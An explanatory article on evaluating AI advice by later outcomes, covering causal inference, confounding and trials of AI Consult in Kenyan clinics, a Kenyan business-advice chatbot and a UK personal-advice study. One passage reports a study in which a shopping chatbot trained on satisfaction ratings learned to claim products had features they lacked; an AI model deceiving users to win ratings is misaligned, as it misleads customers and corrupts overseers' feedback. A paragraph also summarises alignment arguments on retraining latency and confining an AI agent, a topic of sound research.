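# Judging AI Advice by Its Later Outcomes: Confounding, Missing Counterfactuals and Methods of Attribution

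## Why a good outcome does not show that the advice was good

Outcome-based evaluation of AI advice means judging a recommendation by what later happened to the people who received it. Hospitals do this when they count deaths among patients whose doctors used a diagnostic program, and ordinary users do it when they return to a chatbot because its last suggestion worked. The method is appealing because people want advice for the sake of results, and they can count results without understanding how the system arrived at its recommendation. But advice is only one of many causes of a result. Most of the tools for separating its effect from the others come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what an action changes. Statisticians developed these tools for medicine, farming and schooling long before chatbots existed.

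### One person, two possible outcomes

Suppose that Ana, who has had back pain for a year, asks an AI model whether to have an operation. The model recommends it, she goes ahead, and a year later the pain is gone. Her outcome is coded as 1 if the pain is gone after a year and 0 if it is still there. Statisticians call her outcome with the advice, Y₁, and the outcome she would have had without it, Y₀, her potential outcomes. The one that did not happen is her counterfactual. The single-case effect of the advice is Y₁ − Y₀. Ana's Y₁ is 1. If she would have chosen the operation anyway, or if her back would have healed by itself, Y₀ is also 1 and the advice had no effect on her outcome. If the pain would have stayed without the advice, Y₀ is 0 and the advice caused her recovery. Ana's recovery is equally compatible with both possibilities.

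Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the advice, so nobody can observe the advice's effect on that person. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It also argued that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. Whether the advice helped Ana may therefore depend on whether she would otherwise have asked a surgeon or nobody.

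Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing relevant changes between two trials. A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on credits the switch, because the room was otherwise the same a second earlier. Ana cannot return to the state she was in before surgery, so this method does not work in her case. The other is to estimate the average effect in a population instead of the effect on one person. The average effect is the mean of Y₁ over everyone minus the mean of Y₀ over everyone, and different people can provide information about each mean.

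However, a treatment with no average effect can still affect individuals. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine a heart transplant offered to 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die if all of them had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Similarly, an AI model with no average effect on its users' health might have no effect on any of them, or it might help some and harm as many others.

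### Good decisions and good results

Whether the advice was sound is a separate question from whether it changed Ana's outcome. Whether a decision is sound depends on the options, the probabilities and the value of each possible result, as far as anyone could know them at the time. For example, an operation that 92 in 100 patients survive may be the right choice even for a patient who dies from it.

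People often accept this principle but fail to apply it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions along with the relevant probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, at widely separated points in the questionnaire, once when the operation succeeded and once when the man died. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the mean rating was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. When the last eight students were asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

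The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey switched to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler could have no extra information about the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received a mean rating of 7.5 when the gambler won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings also depended on how a declined gamble would have turned out. Taking the safe $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

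Their last experiment most resembles deciding whether to trust an adviser again. Students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose card decks for both of them, with red cards paying $20. In one version, the classmate had drawn first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to a half-red deck, and had either won both times or lost both times. Switching made more sense after a losing draw, which suggested that the first deck was poor, so the classmates who lost had made the better decision. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to delegate and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

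These were small samples of students, but the central finding has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. The mean rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. Among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count, ratings were still 0.75 points higher after success.

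Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. An outcome can be informative when the judge does not know what the adviser knew, and a run of similar decisions can teach people about probabilities nobody knew beforehand. Both conditions often apply to AI advice, since users can seldom inspect the basis of a recommendation.

One good outcome is very weak evidence that the advice helped. Suppose that a kind of advice either does nothing, leaving the chance of success at 50%, or raises it to 55%. A success is then 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely if the advice helps as if it does not, so someone who started out undecided should move from 50% to about 52% confidence that it helps. A failure has a ratio of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and would move the same person from 50% down to about 47%. Because successes and failures nearly cancel out, it typically takes around 600 cases to reach odds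 of 20 to 1 that the advice helps, if it does. That figure assumes that the 50% baseline is already known. If the baseline has to be estimated from a comparison group, the usual formula gives about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Many outcomes and a misleading comparison

Companies and hospitals can collect thousands of cases, which solves the shortage of information. But more cases do not remove the bias that arises when the cases where advice is followed differ from those where it is not. In an invented example, doctors receive the same AI recommendation for 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and follow it for most of the severe cases but few of the mild ones.

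| | Followed the advice | Did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| All cases | 33 of 100 died | 18 of 100 died |

Among both severe and mild cases, patients who followed the advice died less often than those who didn't. An administrator who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the advice kills people, because that row compares patients who followed it, who were mostly severe cases, with patients who didn't, who were mostly mild ones. Severity affects both whether patients follow the advice and whether they die, and the distortion this causes is called confounding.

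In Holland's formula, the raw difference between two groups equals the effect of the advice plus the distortion, which is the difference that would have existed anyway. If severity is the only other thing separating the groups, then without the advice half of the followers' 80 severe cases and a tenth of their 20 mild ones would have died. That makes 42 deaths, 24 more than among the non-followers. The advice saved 9 of the followers, which leaves the 15 extra deaths in the bottom row.

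The solution is to compare people who followed the advice with people who did not, separately for severe and mild cases, and then weight the two kinds of case equally. In a population that is half severe and half mild, the death rate is (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5% if everyone follows the advice and (50 + 10)/2 = 30% if nobody does. Hernán and Robins give an example in which aspirin halves the risk of death, but physicians prescribe it mainly to patients at high risk, so aspirin users die 1.5 times as often as other people. A doctor who skips the adjustment and looks only at that ratio would withhold a drug that helps her patients.

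Confounding can also make advice look better than it is. If the people who follow a chatbot's suggestions are more careful and wealthier than those who don't, they will do better even when the suggestions are useless. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences, and a patient's file may include a severity score but not whether the patient had family at home.

### What randomisation does

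In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to get the advice or not. If the 200 patients had been assigned this way, each group would have had about 50 severe and 50 mild cases, and the unadjusted death rates would have been near 22.5% and 30%. Random assignment also balances family support and every other unmeasured difference, apart from chance imbalances, which shrink as the groups grow.

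Hernán and Robins imagine that research assistants mix up the two groups and treat the wrong one. The expected result is the same, because a coin toss decided who went into each group. They call such groups exchangeable, meaning that each can stand in for the other's counterfactual. The people who did not get the advice show what would have happened, on average, to the people who did get it if they had gone without it.

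A trial can randomly assign who receives advice, but usually not who follows it. A fair comparison therefore keeps everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they followed the AI's advice, because selecting only those who did reintroduces confounding. Even a perfect trial gives only the average effect. In Zeus's family, it would show no difference and could not identify the six people whom the transplant would kill. A trial also relies on the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on the advice others received, and a trial on a few patients may not show what happens once the advice changes the setting in which everyone acts.

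### Why delay makes matters worse

Many of the outcomes people care about most, such as survival, earnings and whether a career change was wise, take years to appear, and other causes keep acting in the meantime. In a randomised trial, these causes affect both groups alike, so they do not bias the comparison, but they add noise that makes the effect of the advice harder to detect. Suppose career advice adds $500 to a person's annual income, and that incomes in the group vary by $2,000 after a month and by $10,000 after five years. The required sample grows with the square of that spread, so detecting the effect after five years takes 25 times as many people.

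Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through trial and reward, face the same problem in a purer form. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the common practice of crediting an action with everything that happens after it, which is right on average but so noisy that a program needs a lot of experience to learn from it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test with 100 successive choices. On one branch, the reward depends on the last choice. On the other, the reward comes early and is decided by a coin toss, whatever the program does. The first branch is worth twice as much to a program that chooses well, but methods that cannot connect a delayed reward to earlier choices end up on the coin-toss branch.

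Dropout can also make ineffective advice look good, even in a randomised trial. Suppose the advice has no effect and 30 of 100 people fare badly in each group, but 20 of those who fared badly in the advice group stop answering the researchers' messages. The remaining records show bad outcomes for 10 of 80 people in that group, or 12.5%, against 30% in the other group. Randomisation balanced the groups at the start of the trial, but it doesn't prevent differences in who stays.

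The AI model changes too. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Among randomised trials that named a model, the median gap between the model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months, and 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family. Half did not specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute most of the lag to researchers' choice of model rather than to the slowness of trials. Trials that used a family still under development tested models no older than those in other kinds of study, although only 22 trials fell into that group. They suggest choosing the newest model when a trial begins, or designing the trial so that researchers can swap the model. Starting with the newest model cannot help much when the outcome takes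 five years, and swapping models means that the trial measures the effect of a changing service instead of the effect of one model.

Evaluators can measure something sooner, but *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that measures that are easy to attribute to the model tend to matter less to patients, while mortality matters a great deal but has many other causes. The quickest measure is whether the user liked the answer, which can be a very poor guide to whether the advice helped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on the ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, partly because the chatbot had learned to describe products as having features they lacked. When the customers saw a simulated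 result of their purchase before rating the chatbot, the value of the purchases rose instead. The customers in these training runs were language models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to people.

Slow and confounded outcomes also weaken an assumption behind some work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, because developers can see errors and retrain the system before the harm adds up. He writes ρ for the most harm a single decision can do and k for the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up. The aim is that over T decisions the system falls short of an aligned one by at most a multiple of ρk√T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025),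 in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on the same condition for an AI research agent confined to an offline data centre. If the training signal has to wait for outcomes, k grows. A system that answers a million questions a day and learns the results a year later will have given another 365 million answers in the meantime. Confounding is a separate problem, because Christiano's argument needs an unbiased training signal and retraining on biased data reproduces the bias. He concedes that feedback on some decisions may not come until "years later", and settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what is knowable at the time. He thinks the basic picture still holds, but for advice about health or money it holds only if someone can judge the advice accurately before the results are in.

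## Diagnostic advice in Kenyan clinics: better decisions, no measured gain in health

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested the same AI adviser in two large studies in 2025. In both, physicians who read the patient records judged that clinicians with the adviser made better decisions, but neither study found a reliable improvement in how patients fared afterwards. Both studies assigned the adviser at random, so confounding is a smaller problem here than in most records of AI advice. The main difficulty is that few patients fare badly after a clinic visit, with or without AI.

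Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2022, two Penda staff members, Korom and Kiptinness, wrote about an older decision aid in *Primary care in Kenya*. They set a demanding test for such tools, which is that the clinician and the computer together must produce a better outcome for the patient than the clinician alone.

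### How AI Consult works

The adviser, AI Consult, runs inside Penda's electronic medical records. When a clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the program sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

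An earlier version of the system, from 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested advice. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and judged that clinicians had adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of them. No patient was harmed as a result, so a count of bad outcomes would have missed all these errors.

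### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without it, 39,849 in all. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 of these visits and scored four parts of each on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results from March onwards were as follows:

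| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

In February, before Penda began coaching clinicians to use AI Consult, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well included zero. Clinicians using AI Consult at first left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues for whom it ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed peer champions and showed clinicians how they ranked against each other, and the share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%.

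Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily produce. About 60% of patients did not answer, so Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, designed a trial around patients' outcomes and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who treated them. Randomly assigning whole groups of people instead of individuals is called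 cluster randomisation. The team chose it because an officer who has learned something from the tool with one patient cannot forget it for the next.

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, decided which reports met this definition.

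Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes an odds ratio of 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

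The records again looked better with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Yet the team found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while the model cost $0.04 per patient to run.

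### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rates make AI Consult look slightly harmful, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted figure makes it look helpful. Readers of the news coverage could have come away with either impression. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

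A likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. These five of the 16 had some of the largest imbalances:

| Clinic | Patients without AI Consult | Patients with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Langata | 221 | 64 |

Suppose, for illustration, that treatment without AI fails for 3% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that AI Consult cuts both rates by a quarter. With the real patient numbers from those two clinics, treatment would fail for about 25 of the 1,178 patients in the AI group (2.1%) and about 18 of the 986 in the other group (1.8%). The tool would help at both clinics and still look worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is more common. The clinic confounds this comparison, as severity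 did in the invented hospital example.

Such imbalances can easily arise by chance, because 103 officers across 16 clinics is only about six per clinic, and an officer who works many shifts adds all of her patients to one group. Penda's earlier rollout split the officers within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight but do not mention balancing by clinic.

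The adjusted analysis allows each clinic and each officer a different baseline failure rate. It therefore relies mostly on comparisons between patients of the same clinic, and it keeps a few busy officers from dominating the result. Either change could have moved the odds ratio, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed. Since the team used this kind of model throughout, the adjusted figure is a better estimate of the effect than the raw one.

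However, adjustment could not correct for every bias, such as a tendency for sicker patients at one clinic to see a particular officer. At Kawangware, only 24 patients saw an officer without the tool, which leaves almost no comparison group. Adding the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience moved the odds ratio to 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. But adjusting for diagnosis is problematic because AI Consult can change which diagnosis the officer records. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

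### How many patients a clear answer would take

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of patients needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344, and the denominator is 0.005² = 0.000025. Detecting that fall would therefore take about 10,800 patients per group, more than the whole trial enrolled.

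Clustering raises the required sample size further, because two patients of the same officer provide less information than two patients of different officers. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patients per officer and r measures how similar their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a multiplier of 1.5, which implies an r of only 0.006. With that multiplier, detecting the fall to 1.5% takes about 16,200 patients per group.

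The team had planned to detect a much larger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. The formula gives a required total of about 7,700 patients for that effect, after allowing for clustering and a 10% loss to follow-up, so the target of 9,000 was comfortably large enough. But a trial of this size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

Deaths and hospital admissions are the most important outcomes, but they are even rarer, affecting 17 patients without AI Consult and 14 with it. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients per group even before allowing for clustering, which fits the team's estimate of more than 100,000 in total for rare events. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000. Six patients died during the trial. At that rate, detecting a one-quarter fall in deaths alone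 would take an impractical number of patients, roughly 350,000 per group.

At the pace of this trial, enrolling 110,000 patients would take more than two and a half years, and the model being tested would be out of date by then. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial built on routine records could enroll that many patients much faster. Follow-up would be weaker, though, because Penda's routine calls reached fewer than 40% of patients, whereas the trial's research assistants lost only about 1%.

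### What could explain the result

The interval excludes a halving of failures, so the large benefit the trial was designed to detect is unlikely. The data are consistent with a small benefit or none.

Any benefit is likely to be small. Suppose that every treatment failure follows from a treatment error, that AI Consult prevents 13% of these errors, as in the first study, and that the prevented errors are no more dangerous than the rest. Failures would then fall from 2.0% to about 1.74%, and detecting that difference would take some 43,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. Many failures have other causes, which would make the reduction smaller. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves, which leaves little room for better reasoning to change the result. But red alerts are meant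 to catch the most dangerous errors, and preventing those could do more good than preventing an average error.

The 14-day follow-up may also have been too short. It was long enough to see whether a fever had gone, but the benefits of treating high blood pressure appear over years. If AI Consult were producing such benefits, though, officers using it should already have been diagnosing high blood pressure more often. Officers newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

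The physician panel's review of 1,000 red alerts also suggests that officers left good advice unused. The panel rated 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike Penda in March 2025, the trial team added no incentives to follow the advice, so the trial estimates the effect of having the tool under ordinary conditions. The effect might have been larger if officers had followed the advice more closely. Analysing only the cases where officers complied would lose the benefit of randomisation, as the biostatistician Lumley (2026) noted about a trial of an AI stethoscope.

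Contact between the groups could also have hidden a benefit. Officers with and without AI Consult worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, so advice to one officer might have helped another's patients. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool.

Earlier experience with AI Consult may have mattered more than either. The first study ended on 18 April and the trial began enrolling on 22 April, in the same network and with a similar number of clinicians, so many officers in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. During the first study, the share of visits in which the program's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some errors unprompted. If those lessons lasted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with officers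 who had already learned from it. This would explain the lack of a measured difference between the groups, but so would the tool having no effect on patients, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether better decisions are evidence of better health

One reason to measure decisions rather than patient outcomes is that errors are common and treatment failures are rare, so a few thousand records are enough to show a change in errors. Decisions also come before most of the chance events that determine how a patient fares. And if earlier trials have shown that a drug works, prescribing it more often to the right patients is evidence of benefit even without a count of recoveries.

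A better decision could matter to a patient without affecting the trial's main result, which counted treatment failures within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy at Penda who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, the defect might well have caused no treatment failure in those 14 days. One case cannot show how often this happens.

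Good decisions can also lead to worse measured outcomes. In the first study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. If a clinician rightly refuses an antibiotic, the dissatisfied patient may therefore go to another clinic, and an evaluator who counts such visits as failures would rate the clinician lower.

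The main objection to judging the tool by clinicians' decisions is that the physicians in both studies graded written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the first study, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examines a patient properly but writes little may score worse than one who does the same examination and records it in full. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same kind of records, the models' grades showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, compared with 13% from the physicians' grades. Korom's team concedes that the models' figures may be larger because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

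A reviewer who works from notes also cannot see what the clinician overlooked or left out. If a clinician never noticed a child's laboured breathing, a neat record of a mild cold will look correct. The physicians in Penda's first study often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, this disagreement should make a difference between the groups harder to detect rather than favour the tool.

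The trial's checks on specific actions are stronger evidence against the tool. Better overall ratings for treatment plans should mean that officers did something different for their patients, but the team found no clear change when it checked specific prescriptions and diagnoses separately. Some of these checks involved few patients, and the interval for correct antibiotic use ran from 0.48 to 1.55, which is compatible with either a real improvement or a real decline. The two studies are good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians record and moderate evidence that it improves what they do. Any claim about health still depends on an estimate of how much harm the avoided errors would have caused.

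Researchers can narrow that gap without waiting for deaths. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and liked the advice, but neither fact shows that the changes were right. A physician who has examined the patient can notice a sign that the health worker missed, and a blood test can show whether a patient treated for malaria had it.

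## Business and personal advice from chatbots: who follows it, and compared with what

When a chatbot gives advice about prices or a marriage, there is usually no agreed standard for a good decision and no equivalent of a physician panel to check it, so researchers have to rely more on outcomes than they did in Penda's clinics. Two randomised trials, one with business owners in Kenya and one with members of the public in Britain, found average effects close to zero. The interpretation of those averages depends on who acted on the advice and what the comparison group got instead.

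### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) mainly examined whether AI advice raises the revenue and profits of small firms. The researchers recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been trading for a year. After three rounds of surveys, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a business training guide from the International Labour Organization. Both groups received regular reminders to use the assistant or guide they had been given.

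Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys, and 97% completed all four. The team combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much businesses typically differ. It had also planned in advance to analyze businesses below and above the pre-trial median separately.

| | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
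|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Initially weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Initially stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal version in *Management Science*, estimates that the assistant made weaker businesses' results nearly 10% worse and says stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%. The average effect is near zero because the effects on the two halves largely cancel out.

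### What the owners did with the advice

Both halves used the assistant in much the same way. Among the weaker owners, 88% asked it at least one question, compared with 84% of the stronger ones, and both groups asked about similar topics. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which half the business belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better when given the assistant's answers.

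The average owner received about 24 suggestions, more than most could carry out, and the weaker and stronger halves reported making different changes. In the weaker half, 39% of the comparison group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant used 20% more uncommon words than stronger owners without it, which the team interprets as a sign that they tailored changes to their businesses. One of them began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a new source of power for blackouts.

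This would explain the losses, because a price cut that brings in no extra customers lowers profits. But nobody randomly assigned which suggestions the owners carried out, and the text analysis does not show that the owners who cut prices were the ones who lost money. Otis and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They found no clear change in either half in the factors they had registered in advance as possible explanations, such as management practices and use of technology.

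In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers attribute the split between stronger and weaker businesses to judgement, and one of them, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice. Past profits are only a rough proxy for judgement or expertise. A stronger business may also have the cash to buy gaming accessories, or a location where new ideas become profitable faster. The two-month follow-up is also a problem because advertising costs money immediately, while the customers it attracts may return for years. The surveys could have captured the cost of the advice and missed much of the benefit.

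### How firm the split is

Subgroup findings are often distrusted because a researcher who tries enough splits will eventually find one that looks real. If there are no true differences, about one split in 20 will pass the usual 5% test by chance. Otis and colleagues registered three splits, by past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, and only past performance mattered. They also directly tested the gap between the two performance halves, which is better than noting that only one half's result is statistically significant. If the assistant affected both halves equally, a gap as large as theirs would arise about 1.3% of the time. A simple correction for trying three splits multiplies this by three, giving 3.9%. In their most cautious alternative analysis, the figure is 3.3% before the correction and 9.9% after it.

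The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. The interval for the gain includes zero, and the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.10 when the team capped extreme results more tightly, so some of the gain probably came from a few very successful businesses. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. Otis and colleagues first reported a gain of just over 20% for the stronger half, then later 15%. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East presents the 15% gain as fact, without the "may" used in the journal.

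Otis and colleagues compared weak businesses that had the assistant with weak businesses that did not, which accounts for regression to the mean. Some businesses were in the weaker half only because they had a few bad months before the trial, and these would tend to recover with or without advice. Some of the stronger ones had been lucky and would tend to slip back. An evaluator who compared each business with its own past would mistake these changes for an effect of the assistant.

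A trial in Uganda may provide a further test. Anderson (2026) registered *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, an experiment with 332 business owners in Kampala that runs until the end of 2027. It has about half as many owners as the Kenyan trial, so it will have less statistical power to detect a gap between subgroups.

### Twenty minutes of personal advice

The British trial came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and is reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 UK residents in July 2025. Each participant chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships, then had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the conversation. Eight were about the participant's chosen area and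 covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the comparison group talked about a hobby or interest.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. The chatbot's access to personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

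The team combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and similar matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores (interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). At that point, people whose chatbot had their personal details were doing slightly better than people whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group.

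These results rely on participants' own reports. Nobody checked whether they had called a doctor or spoken to their partner, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. Three weeks is also too short to judge a career change. Even an accurate well-being score can be the wrong measure for some advice. For example, someone who has a lump examined at a chatbot's suggestion may spend those weeks worrying and still be much better off.

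The trial also covered only one short conversation, and a filter replaced potentially harmful answers before participants saw them. It therefore provides little evidence about people who confide in an unfiltered chatbot every day for months, as some people in the lawsuits over chatbot conversations did.

### Why followers make a poor comparison

The chatbot's advice looks much better if one compares only the participants who followed it with those who ignored it. At the follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among those who followed it. A company with records of its own users but no comparison group could present that figure as the benefit of its product.

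However, the gap also appeared in the hobby group, at 0.17. Tips about a hobby are unlikely to do more for people than advice on their health, work or relationships. More plausibly, people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better over time. People who answer one question agreeably may also answer the next that way. Luettgau and colleagues add that acting on any advice might be good for people, which their data cannot rule out.

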